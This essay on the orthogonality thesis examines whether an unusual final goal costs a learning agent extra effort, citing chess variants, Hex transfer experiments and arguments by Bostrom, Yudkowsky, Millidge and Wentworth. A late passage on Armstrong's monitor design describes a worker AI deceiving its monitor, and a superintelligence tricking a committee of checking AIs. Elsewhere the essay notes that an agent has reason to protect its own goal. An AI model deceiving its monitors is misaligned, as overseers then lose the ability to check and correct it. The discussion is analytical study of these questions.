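# General Learning Ability and the Cost of Unusual Goals

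## What an unusual goal could cost a learning agent

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goal, meaning whatever it pursues for its own sake. A highly capable agent could therefore want almost anything, including things that strike people as pointless. The thesis leaves open how much extra work an unusual goal would require, where an unusual goal is one far from those that the agent's training, design or surroundings would ordinarily favour. Real agents have limited computing power and rely on learned shortcuts, some of which suit only one goal. An agent with an unusual goal may have to work out for itself what other agents get with little effort. This extra work could be small and temporary, or it could grow as fast as the agent does.

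### The thesis and its forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He argued that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent that wants only to count grains of sand could be very intelligent in this sense, even if some philosophers would call its goal irrational. Bostrom allowed exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that his claim was about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard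 in practice.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it. His stock example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and that the only difficulty in pursuing the goal is finding out which actions would achieve it. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens paying a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should manage at least as well. The thesis excludes goals that nobody could achieve however much they were paid, such as making the number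 of apples on a table both even and odd. It also allows for particular designs that accept only certain goals, since it claims only that some suitable design exists.

Only the strong form addresses whether an unusual goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky defends it mainly by arguing that questions about means have the same answers whoever asks them. The weak form would be true even if a paperclip maximiser needed a thousand times the computing power of its rivals.

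The AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a different distinction in the essay *Orthogonality is expensive*, between orthogonality in design, where one can build an agent for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime, where a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Switching is much more demanding, because the agent has to keep knowledge that its present goal never uses. A small example is Multi Variant Stockfish, a version of the open-source chess program Stockfish that plays a dozen or more chess-like games with different rules and aims. Its maintainers say it is "a bit slower" than plain Stockfish, and they direct anyone who wants only ordinary chess at full strength to the original.

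An agent with a single, fixed goal does not need this flexibility, even if the goal is unusual, because it can discard whatever fails to serve that goal. Millidge's argument against separable goals concerns agents that switch between goals, so it does not settle how much a fixed, unusual goal would disadvantage an agent. The two problems overlap when an agent inherits skills learned under a different goal, because it must then redirect those skills to its own goal once, as a switching agent does repeatedly.

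### Why learned shortcuts depend on the goal

Losing chess, or antichess, uses the board, pieces and starting position of ordinary chess, but a player wins by running out of legal moves, usually by losing all their pieces. This happens faster because players must capture whenever they can, and the king can be captured like any other piece.

A player with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to its end in either chess or losing chess. To switch between them, it would only have to change which final positions it labels as wins and which as losses. A computer search has proved that White can force a win in losing chess by opening with the king's pawn, one square forward. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, points out that forced captures made this search feasible, and that it is still far beyond a human player.

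In ordinary chess, a player has about thirty legal moves a turn, so looking ten half-moves ahead without pruning means considering about 600 trillion lines. Human and machine players therefore look only some way ahead, then judge the position by a heuristic, a learned shortcut that replaces the full search. The most familiar heuristic is counting material. Pav used about three million games from the chess server Lichess to estimate how much each extra piece raises a player's chance of winning, adjusting for differences in skill. Measured in pawns, the estimates were 2.9 for a knight, 3.2 for a bishop, 4.6 for a rook and 9.6 for a queen. In 1.6 million games of losing chess, most pieces had negative values.

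An expert who switches from one game to the other keeps much of their skill, because the pieces move the same way and looking ahead is just as useful. But an expert who also keeps the old scale of values will search skilfully for ways to lose. This dependence of learned heuristics on the goal they were learned for is called entanglement. It arises in machine learning whenever designers save computation by storing plans in a policy, a learned rule that goes straight from situations to actions. *Orthogonality is expensive* notes that a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another.

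It might seem that the expert could simply put a minus sign in front of the old values. The source code of the multi-variant Stockfish holds separate values for each game, in the program's internal units, and they show why this fails:

| Piece | Ordinary chess, middlegame | Ordinary chess, endgame | Losing chess, middlegame | Losing chess, endgame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 124 | 206 | −108 | −165 |
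| Knight | 781 | 854 | −155 | 194 |
| Bishop | 825 | 915 | −270 | 133 |
| Rook | 1,276 | 1,380 | −472 | 56 |
| Queen | 2,538 | 2,682 | −114 | −218 |

Neither the program's piece values for losing chess nor Pav's, which come from human play, match the ordinary chess values with the signs flipped. Flipping the signs would make the queen by far the worst piece to hold, about twice as bad as a rook. In the program's middlegame values, the rook is about four times as bad as the queen, and by the endgame knights, bishops and rooks are worth keeping. Pav's figures rank the queen as worse than the rook, but they also make bishops and rooks useful late in the game. Pav also believes that position matters far more than material in losing chess. If so, a newcomer has to learn to rely less on counting pieces.

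Some changes of goal do less damage. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated the values of chess pieces under altered rules, using games played in each variant by AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In a variant where stalemate was a win instead of a draw, the values stayed close to those of ordinary chess. So the damage probably depends on how far the new goal is from the one the agent learned under.

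The board game Hex offers a cleaner test of a changed goal than losing chess, where compulsory capture also changes the play. Hex players take turns placing stones, and whoever joins their own two sides of the board wins; in misère Hex, that player loses. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues trained one neural network on each version for 20 hours, on boards of the same size. They then had each network play the other version against the network trained on it, and neither won any of 300 games.

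They then trained each network for 20 more hours on its new game. The network that had started with ordinary Hex won 98% of its games against a network trained only on misère Hex for 20 hours. Its earlier training had evidently helped, which the 0% result did not show, but how much it helped is unclear because this network had twice the total training. The network that switched from misère to ordinary Hex won 45%, so its earlier training gave it no head start. A network that switched to misère Hex from ordinary Hex on a larger board won only 3%, so its earlier training seems to have interfered. Resetting its last layers before the retraining did not help, which suggests that the old goal had also influenced earlier layers.

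Some designers build the division into the network. In Tablut, an old Nordic board game, one side tries to bring its king to safety and the other tries to capture it. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) describes a network with a separate set of outputs for each side and a shared trunk that learns features useful to both, such as how freely pieces can move. The trunk is meant to hold what might be called convergent skill, which is useful for almost any final goal. On a larger scale, such skill would include modelling the world, planning, and learning.

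### A simple cost model

Let k stand for a level of capability and g for a goal. Then

total cost = G(k) + s(g,k)

where G(k), the general cost, is what it takes to acquire the convergent skills at level k, and s(g,k), the goal-specific cost, is what the agent must spend beyond that to be equally capable at its own goal. The unit could be computing time or amount of experience, so long as it is the same for both. Dividing s by G gives the price ratio. For a chess player, G covers the moves and the skill of looking ahead, and s covers the piece values and everything else that would have to change if the aim were reversed.

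What matters is how s behaves as G grows. The figures here are invented, and in all three cases s starts at 10 when G is 100:

| General cost G | Price ratio if s stays at 10 | Price ratio if s grows with the square root of G | Price ratio if s stays at a tenth of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If s stays at 10, the agent takes on the burden once and can spread it over everything it does later. If s grows with the square root of G, the burden keeps growing and reaches 100 by the last row, but it still shrinks relative to the rest. The relative handicap stays the same only if s grows in proportion to G.

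This difference came up between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the comments on the Arbital entry. Yudkowsky proposed to count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which efficiency approaches 100% as the system grows more sophisticated. A permanent 5% loss, relative to a rival whose goal causes no loss, would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's. Christiano did not think a loss of this size would be catastrophic. In his toy model, two projects compete, and the productivity of each varies at random, typically by a factor of two. The project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. The handicap matters more if there are many competitors, or if the contest lasts long enough for luck to average out.

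No agent has a goal-specific cost of zero, however. Someone who plays ordinary chess has to learn piece values too. The penalty for an unusual goal u, compared with an ordinary goal o, is therefore the difference

s(u,k) − s(o,k)

and this can be much smaller than the price ratio suggests. Say that G is 100, the unusual goal costs 10 and the ordinary one 8. The price ratio is 10%, but the penalty is 2, or less than 2% of the 108 that the ordinary agent spends in all. It could even be negative, if the unusual goal happened to be a simple one. Part of what makes a goal ordinary is that others have already paid for it: a beginner at chess learns from a teacher that a rook is worth five pawns, and the beginner at losing chess may have nobody to ask.

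### What the "paid once" argument needs

To conclude that an unusual goal costs an agent something once, and little in proportion later on, one needs four steps:

1. Most of the skill that makes an agent capable is convergent.
2. An agent with an unusual goal can come to acquire that skill.
3. A general learner can produce the remaining heuristics cheaply.
4. The goal survives the learning.

Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, and that becoming better at thinking is usually one of them. This idea, which he calls instrumental convergence, supports the claim that most skill is convergent. He limits it by noting that an agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own, and that the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. Even if intelligence helps with nearly every goal, it doesn't follow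 that most of what a given agent has learned would too. The Hex networks had learned a great deal in 20 hours, but at first they won no games under the reversed rule.

Even if an agent with an unusual goal is able to learn the skill it needs, it still has to learn it. Bostrom expects agents to recognise the use of intermediate aims like this more reliably as they become more intelligent. But at the start, an agent may be too limited to see that studying would serve its goal. Something else, such as training on other tasks, would then have to develop its abilities until it could.

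To produce the remaining heuristics with little effort, an agent needs general learning ability, the capacity to become competent at new tasks, including by producing the shortcuts they need. A chess experiment described in *Comments on piece values*, a post on Lichess, is somewhat encouraging. Stockfish kept its normal search but scored positions at random. A statistical fit to the resulting games still ranked the pieces correctly, with the queen at 5.1 pawns, the rook at 3.6, the bishop at 2.2 and the knight at 1.8. These values are too low, but nobody had put them in, and the method does not depend on the ordinary aim of chess. However, a handful of piece values is a very small heuristic, and programs of the AlphaZero type need far richer ones. Soemers and colleagues observe that developers generally train these programs from scratch for every new game, so each new goal requires the full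 training again even though the learning method is general.

The last step is that the agent keeps its goal. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still wants it later. He admits exceptions, for example when part of a complicated goal takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. But an agent can have a reason to protect its goal without being able to do so. Someone who takes up ordinary chess to sharpen their lookahead for losing chess may come to enjoy winning material and never go back. In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky counts trouble of this kind against the thesis, because if some goals were especially hard for an agent to keep, they would involve a difficulty beyond the task itself, which the strong form rules out.

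## The view that the cost is paid once

Even if an agent's shortcuts depend on the goal under which it learned them, an unusual goal may cost it little. Working out how to make paperclips mostly means working out how the world behaves, and an agent that can do this for one purpose can probably do it for another. On this view, the agent bears the cost of learning general skill once, as every capable agent must, and then uses that skill to find the shortcuts its own goal needs. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the Oxford philosopher Stuart Armstrong have each made part of this argument, though none of them put it in terms of a price ratio.

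### Making paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry imagines aliens who pay for paperclips. His argument rests on two questions of fact: how many paperclips a given plan would yield, and how to find a plan that would yield many. An engineer who took up the aliens' offer would approach these questions with the same metallurgy and logistics as for any other product, and would still eat, because starving would reduce the number of paperclips made.

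An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same two questions. If it did worse than the people the aliens pay, something other than the task's difficulty would have to be holding it back. For example, it might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless its goal is, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should.

He makes the same argument about curiosity. A paperclip maximiser has no interest in physics as such, but it would study electromagnetism for as long as doing so led to more paperclips. Anyone who predicts that it would neglect electromagnetism, and so fall behind more curious agents, has noticed that studying the subject would lead to more paperclips in the end. An agent at least as good at estimating consequences would notice this too.

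Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement is a step towards almost any final goal because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Decision theory precisely defines one part of this benefit, the value of a piece of information, as the expected result of the best decision with it minus the expected result of the best decision without it. In the standard model this value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. But knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store, and information that would never change a decision is worth nothing.

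An agent with a narrow goal can still benefit from a great deal of thought. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region of space. It could use resources from elsewhere to build computers and calculate better ways of using the region. He thinks cognitive enhancement matters most to an agent whose goal has no natural limit and which could become the first superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human.

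But Bostrom also says that the useful abilities vary with the agent's goal and situation. For example, an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept certain sets of bets that are bound to lose money, but if it is never offered such bets, it loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are. So enhancement could be useful for nearly every goal, even if different goals call for different enhancements. An unusual goal requires little extra enhancement only if these overlap heavily, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show how much they do.

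### The chain of subgoals

Yudkowsky expects a large overlap because most of an agent's work is on subgoals far removed from its final goal. He makes this argument in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. There he answers the objection that competition will eliminate agents that want resources only for making paperclips, because agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them.

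Let U0 be the paperclip maximiser's final goal. Below it come subgoals W1, W2 and so on, each a means to the one above:

| Level | Aim |
|---|---|
| U0 | Have as many paperclips in the universe as possible |
| W1 | Get matter under control |
| W2 | Explore the universe to find matter |
| W3 | Build interstellar probes |
| W10 | Gather the materials for a probe in one place |
| W20 | Lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium |
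| W25 | Move the left controller upward |

The single line is a simplification, since real plans branch. The agent must also reach each subgoal in a way that doesn't spoil the goals above it. If W1′ is simply getting matter under control, then W1 is doing so in a way that keeps the expected number of paperclips, E[U0 | W1], high. Sealing the matter in a vault that nobody can open would satisfy W1′ but not W1.

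An agent with U1, the goal of acquiring and hoarding resources, in place of U0 also needs probes, so it too must gather titanium, lay rails and move the controller. Its rails have to suit its cart, and its cart has to suit its probe, just as the paperclip maximiser's do. By W25 either agent has to meet some two dozen conditions, and dropping the top one saves very little thinking, because nearly all of it goes into designing a working probe and a factory that can build it.

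At that depth, an efficient planner also doesn't consult its final goal at most steps. It can lay track without considering what the titanium is for, because the answer would rarely change what it does. Yudkowsky makes an exception for choices with large and distant consequences. For example, if the agent could get the rails laid by building a separate superintelligence whose only goal is to lay rails, it should check that option against all its higher-level goals.

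The conditions matter in practice because the rewards people give AI systems often mix final goals with things people want only as means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment. An agent that came to value resources for themselves, because they were usually useful, might become very good at collecting them but still serve its original goal badly.

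Yudkowsky then grants, for the sake of argument, that some final goals make the checking require more computation. An agent that wants a flourishing future might have to make sure, in everything it did, that none of its computations were sentient. Suppose this adds 5% to the computation it needs. The agent could avoid the extra 5% by building helpers that simply hoard resources, but it would gain nothing because the helpers would never hand the resources over. A competent agent would therefore do the extra computation and keep pursuing its goal.

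The example shows that an agent has no reason to give up a goal merely because pursuing it takes extra computation. It does not show that the extra computation is temporary, since a constant 5% increase in all computation keeps the price ratio level. Suppose an agent makes N choices, checks a fraction f of them against its final goal, and uses an extra amount of computation d for each check because the goal is unusual. The total extra computation is then f × d × N. Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that f and d are both small, since most choices need no distant check, and a check against paperclips is hardly more difficult than a check against hoarding. But if f is 2% and d is half the computation of an ordinary choice, the agent needs 1% more computation whether it makes a thousand choices or a billion. That percentage falls only if f or d falls as the agent becomes more capable. This may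 well happen, because longer plans have a larger share of low-level steps, where checks are rarest, though Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky lists several ways in which it might not.

### A planner that accepts many goals

An agent can lower d if it has a method that takes little effort to find shortcuts for goals it has never pursued. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) argues that people have such a method. He describes an acquaintance called Benito, whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Benito did most of his tasks only once, and did them decently.

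Wentworth attributes this partly to general-purpose search, a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. The process doesn't have to handle every goal that anyone could state, which would be computationally infeasible. It rules out whole classes of plans at once, rather than generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that shops are everywhere but free hours are scarce, so they choose a time first and then pick whichever shop is near. They also remember that frozen food must go straight home, which suggests going at the end of the day.

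Such a planner can also call itself to solve part of a problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can first find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. So even a planner with a single final goal has to accept many goals, because each subgoal is itself a goal. Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* treats the ability to switch between goals as an addition that requires extra resources, but an agent that breaks its plans into parts has already spent some of them.

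Search is slow without heuristics, and a planner that had to learn a new set for every task would not be general. Wentworth's main answer is problem relaxation, a method of producing heuristics on demand:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore most of them.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use its solution to guide the search through the full problem.

In a maze, the walls are the constraints. Without them, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate, and no real route can be shorter. Suppose the exit is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the entrance, and two corridors lead from the entrance, each 20 metres long. One runs east to a junction that is, in a straight line, about 41 metres from the exit, so any route through it must be at least 61 metres long. The other runs west to a junction whose straight-line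 distance from the exit is about 64 metres, so any route through it must be at least 84 metres long. The agent tries the east first. If it finds a route of 75 metres there, it can stop, because any route through the western junction would be longer. This procedure is called A* search. If someone moves the exit, the agent only has to put in new coordinates.

Wentworth also claims that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, choosing a time first is a good rule for anyone with a crowded calendar, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday, but a poor one for someone with time to spare. He explains this partly by saying that heuristics come from relaxing constraints, and most constraints, such as the laws of physics or a limited budget, are the same for every goal in a given environment. The same few constraints also tend to be the tightest, whatever the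 goal. He adds that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities, while noise wipes out the details. A car maker and a bridge builder can both follow the price of steel without knowing anything about particular mines.

Wentworth's earlier essay *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) describes a maze containing a long chain of walls with a single opening. Every shortest route from one side of the chain to the other goes through that gap. Finding the chain can take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worth doing for a single route, but knowing where the chain is makes later searches shorter, wherever the routes start and end. If finding it took an hour and knowing it saved ten minutes per search, six searches would make up for the hour. In the cost model, acquiring this kind of knowledge is part of the general cost.

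The same essay describes an experiment in which groups of people moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings, but they got little better at predicting how other settings would perform. Wentworth expects that people would learn more about the mechanism if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels. If so, an agent that has only pursued one goal in one environment may be very skilful and still lack the understanding it would need to change goals.

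An agent can also store solutions to recurring subproblems. Wentworth does not count these as heuristics, because they speed up a search without guiding it, but the distinction makes little difference to the cost. Agents with very different goals need to raise money or cross a city, so an agent with an unusual goal can reuse solutions that others found for ordinary purposes.

### Whether training produces such a planner

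None of this helps an agent that has no general planner. Wentworth thinks that evolution and machine learning both tend to produce one, because they favour compact solutions. If a solution depends on only some of a neural network's parameters (its adjustable values), the rest can vary freely. The fewer parameters a solution fixes, the more settings of the network carry it out, and the more likely training is to find one of them. Take a toy network with 100 parameters, each either on or off. A solution that fixes 20 of them leaves 2^80 possible settings, while one that fixes 30 leaves 2^70, about a thousandth as many. A system that meets many kinds of problem could store a separate method for each, but a single planner with a few general heuristics would take up less space. Planning also involves solving subproblems, so the planner saves even more space if it can handle those too.

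Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, added a reason that does not depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often meet situations unlike any they have seen before, so they cannot have memorised a response. Where failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a new response will last. Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence came from selection for coping with entirely new environments, and Wentworth agreed that he had missed an important point. Constantly changing circumstances also reduce the penalty for an unusual goal, s(u,k) − s(o,k), by raising s(o,k). An agent with an ordinary goal has ready-made shortcuts, but these go out of date too, and it has to produce new ones by the same general means as everyone else.

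Ivan Vendrov had argued against learned search in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce error. In effect, it favors the best approximate answer the network can compute with a fixed amount of processing and memory. A search uses some of these resources every time it runs, and Vendrov thought the network would often do better to use them for a richer set of direct responses. He suggested that human programmers like short programs that search because their own time is worth more than the computer's. He made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly because they used the word "search" differently. Vendrov meant evaluating many candidates before choosing one, while Wentworth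 meant general problem-solving of any kind.

After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov agreed that general methods of producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, and said he now found this substantially more likely. But he thought the argument about planners that call themselves applied only to networks that feed their results back through the same machinery, which the transformers of the time did not do. This doubt is much weaker now that developers train language models to write out long chains of reasoning, because each step they write becomes input to the next.

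He still rejected the argument from compactness. He argued that common training methods penalise large parameter values, but a network with small values does not necessarily have a short description. He also said that if large networks contained compact solutions, engineers should have been able to shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10 or 100, but they managed only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought a factor of two was already a lot, and had some unfinished mathematics suggesting that having small parameter values and having a short description might be roughly equivalent. Models with a few billion parameters have since overtaken GPT-3, so evidently most of its size was not needed for what it could do. But those models were trained on far more data, and a small network does not necessarily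 plan.

### Efficient agents with arbitrary goals

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong instead asks what someone would have to believe to deny that highly intelligent agents could have almost any goal. He makes much the same exceptions as Bostrom, for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals too unwieldy to use.

Anyone who denies the thesis for some other goal G must hold that no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist in the real world. It would follow that a human society could not design one, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. A rich and determined society could not even achieve G by its own efforts, because Armstrong counts the society itself as an algorithm. He finds this last consequence especially hard to reconcile with what people know about human nature. The argument resembles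 Yudkowsky's alien offer, with a society in place of the engineer.

Most of this concerns whether such agents can exist, and an agent can exist even if it cost ten times as much to produce as its rivals. One of Armstrong's constructions bears more directly on cost. It starts with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if somebody made a particular decision. Armstrong connects it to a human-level agent with goal G, which asks what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that serves G best. He regards the two together as a superintelligent agent with that goal. The same Oracle could serve any number of agents, so building it is the general cost. The goal-specific cost is that of one human-level agent, however capable the Oracle becomes.

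This fits the view almost exactly, but the fit depends on where the options come from. If a human-level agent thinks of them, the Oracle can only identify the best of its human-level plans. To do better, the agent would have to ask the Oracle for plans, and the Oracle would then have to search for plans that achieve G and find heuristics that suit G. Armstrong expects this to be possible. Any superintelligence has to devise actions, predict their consequences and choose among them, and he finds it hard to believe that it would lose this skill if the goal changed. The Hex networks did fail when the rule changed, but their training had not rewarded them for handling more than one goal.

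### Achieving a goal and holding it

In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016), a discussion attached to Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, Anton Geraschenko complained that much of the case for the thesis rests on the sheer number of possible minds. He compared this to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. He thought there might well be theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. The discussion then turns to a more specific objection, that the argument from tractability is about how difficult goals are to accomplish, not how difficult they are to hold.

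That is a fair description of the alien offer. The engineer who accepts it still wants what people ordinarily want, and makes paperclips to get it. The engineer's skill also developed in an ordinary way, from childhood interests that long preceded the aliens' arrival. So the example shows that an agent that has already developed its abilities can turn them to a strange task. An agent that had cared only about paperclips from the beginning might never have acquired those abilities.

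Armstrong proposes a way around this. A person held at gunpoint will carry out almost any order carefully, although they only want to survive, and the threat does not make them less intelligent. He suggests combining captor and captive in one system. A worker whose main goal is to survive carries out the tasks, while a monitor measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the worker if progress stops. The monitor need not be intelligent, as long as it can measure that progress. Wages could replace the threat, as they do in a company. The worker can learn under an ordinary goal while the system as a whole pursues G. Armstrong adds that a humanlike worker would soon make G part of its own motivation, as hostages sometimes side with their captors, and the monitor could then be removed.

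Under this arrangement, the goal-specific cost is mostly the cost of the monitor, which is a one-time cost only if the monitor can stay simple. A worker that wants to satisfy its monitor can do so by deceiving it, and gets better at deception as it becomes more capable. Armstrong considers a similar design, in which a committee of human-level AIs checks a superintelligence's actions, and he accepts that it fails if the superintelligence is capable enough to trick any such committee. To prevent this, the monitor would have to improve along with the worker, which would raise its cost. The design is most convincing for goals that are easy to measure, such as a count of paperclips, and for workers that are not much more capable than their monitors. It also leaves open whether an agent that wants G directly would still want G after reflection.

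### Changing the kind of goal

Wentworth's examples also have a weakness, because they change the goal but not its type. When the exit of a maze moves, the agent is still looking for a short route somewhere, whereas trying to lose at chess is a different type of goal from trying to win. Leon Lang, summarising Wentworth's essay in a comment, added that heuristics seem independent of the goal "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching one city or another.

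A maze can show how much survives a change like this. Suppose the agent now has to sweep every corridor instead of reaching an exit. Straight-line distance to an exit is now irrelevant, but the chain of walls with one opening is still useful to know about, because the agent will usually do best to finish one side before going through to the other. Relaxation also still works. If the agent ignores the walk between unswept corridors, the distance left to cover is the total length of those corridors. Adding the distance already walked gives the length of the whole maze plus the distance the agent has retraced. So the new heuristic is to prefer routes with little retracing, and the agent can find it by the same four steps without ever having swept a maze.

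Knowledge of the environment therefore carries over to the new goal, but judgements of how well things are going do not, because they depend on the goal. An agent with an unusual goal has to make those judgements afresh, and the argument that the cost is paid once depends on the agent being able to do so with little effort.

Relaxation works in the maze but does less well in losing chess. The obvious simplification is to assume that the opponent will take one piece on every move. The number of moves left is then the number of pieces left, so every piece counts equally against its owner. In the middlegame, this rule is right that pieces count against their owner, but it misses the large differences between pieces in Stockfish's values, some of which change sign by the endgame. The rule would give a player a start, but the player would need to learn the rest from play. Lang also doubted that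 "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since an agent must already have some sense of how the problem divides up before it can tell which constraints to drop. The walls are an easy choice in a maze, but most problems have no such obvious constraint to drop.

Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, suggested designing a set of tasks to test whether an agent has this ability. He expected an agent that can generate new heuristics for a purpose to do far better on unfamiliar tasks than one that keeps reusing a few good heuristics it has found.

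## The view that the cost returns at every level of capability

An agent that can produce new heuristics for its goal has to keep producing them. As it becomes more capable it takes on harder problems, and the heuristics that worked on easier ones stop being good enough. A club chess player who enters serious tournaments has to refine their whole sense of which positions are worth having. A losing chess player who moves up to that level has to do the same, with far fewer books to learn from. If a fixed share of what a capable agent knows depends on its goal, the goal-specific cost s(g,k) rises in proportion to the general cost G(k), and the price ratio never falls.

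Nobody has argued for exactly this conclusion, but Millidge and Christiano come closest. Millidge explains why efficient agents specialise, and Christiano asks what could keep an agent with an awkward goal permanently behind its rivals.

### Storing plans instead of making them

Millidge starts from a design in which the goal is completely separate from the rest of the agent. The agent has a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function that scores the predictions, and a planner that searches for actions with high scores. A designer could replace any of these without changing the others, so giving the agent an unusual goal would only require writing a new reward function.

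According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Efficient agents therefore store plans in a policy, or in a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Suppose planning one decision takes 1,000 units of computation, consulting a stored policy takes 1, and training the policy takes a million. Training the policy starts to save computation after about 1,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the planner has used a billion units and the agent with the policy has used two million, so the planner has used 500 times as much computation to keep its flexibility.

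The world model can specialise too. Some systems learn everything from reward, including how to represent what they see. Millidge's example is the original work on deep Q-learning, a method that trains a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. Such a network learns only what helps it predict its own reward. If it is rewarded for sorting parcels by weight, nothing in its training leads it to represent their colour. If someone later wants the parcels sorted by colour, its representation will lack the necessary information. Theorems about such models specify exactly which details an agent can drop for a given goal.

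To avoid all this, an agent would have to keep such unused details and pass up shortcuts that exploit the structure of its present task. Millidge concludes that we should neither expect full separation by default nor aim for it. It lies at one end of a Pareto frontier, the range of designs that cannot gain flexibility without losing efficiency, and both people and trained networks lie somewhere in the middle. Millidge leaves the slope of this frontier open, but thinks it will help determine whether there will be a few very general systems or many specialised ones.

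This argument suggests that the cost keeps growing for an agent that must be ready for any goal, because a richer picture of the world contains more details that only other goals would need. An agent with one fixed goal avoids this growing cost. In the example above, it trains its policy once and breaks even after 1,000 decisions, however strange its goal is. An agent that changes goals every 500 decisions spends a million units on each new policy and recovers only half. Millidge's argument therefore implies a recurring cost for switching goals, but no particular growth of s(g,k) for a goal that stays fixed.

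The argument can still apply to a fixed goal if agents with ordinary goals start with ready-made policies. Developers now train most AI systems on human text first, and a system with an ordinary goal might inherit many useful habits from that text that one with an unusual goal would have to unlearn. A commenter on Millidge's essay gave a reason to doubt that this gap is large. The commenter argued that such models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers more or less any goal a human might plausibly have. The commenter thought this was most true before developers add reinforcement learning on outcomes, and guessed that it remains partly true afterward. Human text covers a wide range of subjects, including factories, wire and even losing at chess on purpose. An agent that wants paperclips would find most of what it needs there, although the text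 might contain few examples of anyone wanting paperclips above everything else.

Another commenter concluded that the easiest goals to give a model are those its training resembles. A model trained to chat is easy to direct towards banter and hard to direct towards seeking power, while the reverse is true of a system trained to win long games. On this view, the difficulty of giving a system a particular goal isn't fixed, and developers can raise or lower it by changing what they train on.

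### What the no-free-lunch theorem covers

Millidge describes the trade-off between flexibility and efficiency as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. There are in fact several such theorems, and the mathematician who proved the first of them explains their meaning in Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Write f for a problem, P(f) for the probability that the world poses it, and v(A,f) for how well an algorithm A does on it. The expected performance of A is then

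Σ P(f) × v(A,f)

with the sum running over all possible problems. If every problem is equally likely, this sum comes out the same for every algorithm, provided that one counts only performance on cases the algorithm has not already seen.

An example about the weather shows why. Suppose each day's sky is either blue or green, and the last three days were blue. Two four-day sequences fit the record, one ending in blue and one in green. If all sequences are equally likely, someone who predicts more of the same will be right half the time, and so will someone who always predicts a change. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) extends the record to 1,000 years of blue skies, and green is still as likely as blue tomorrow. Assuming that all problems are equally likely therefore makes the past useless for predicting the future.

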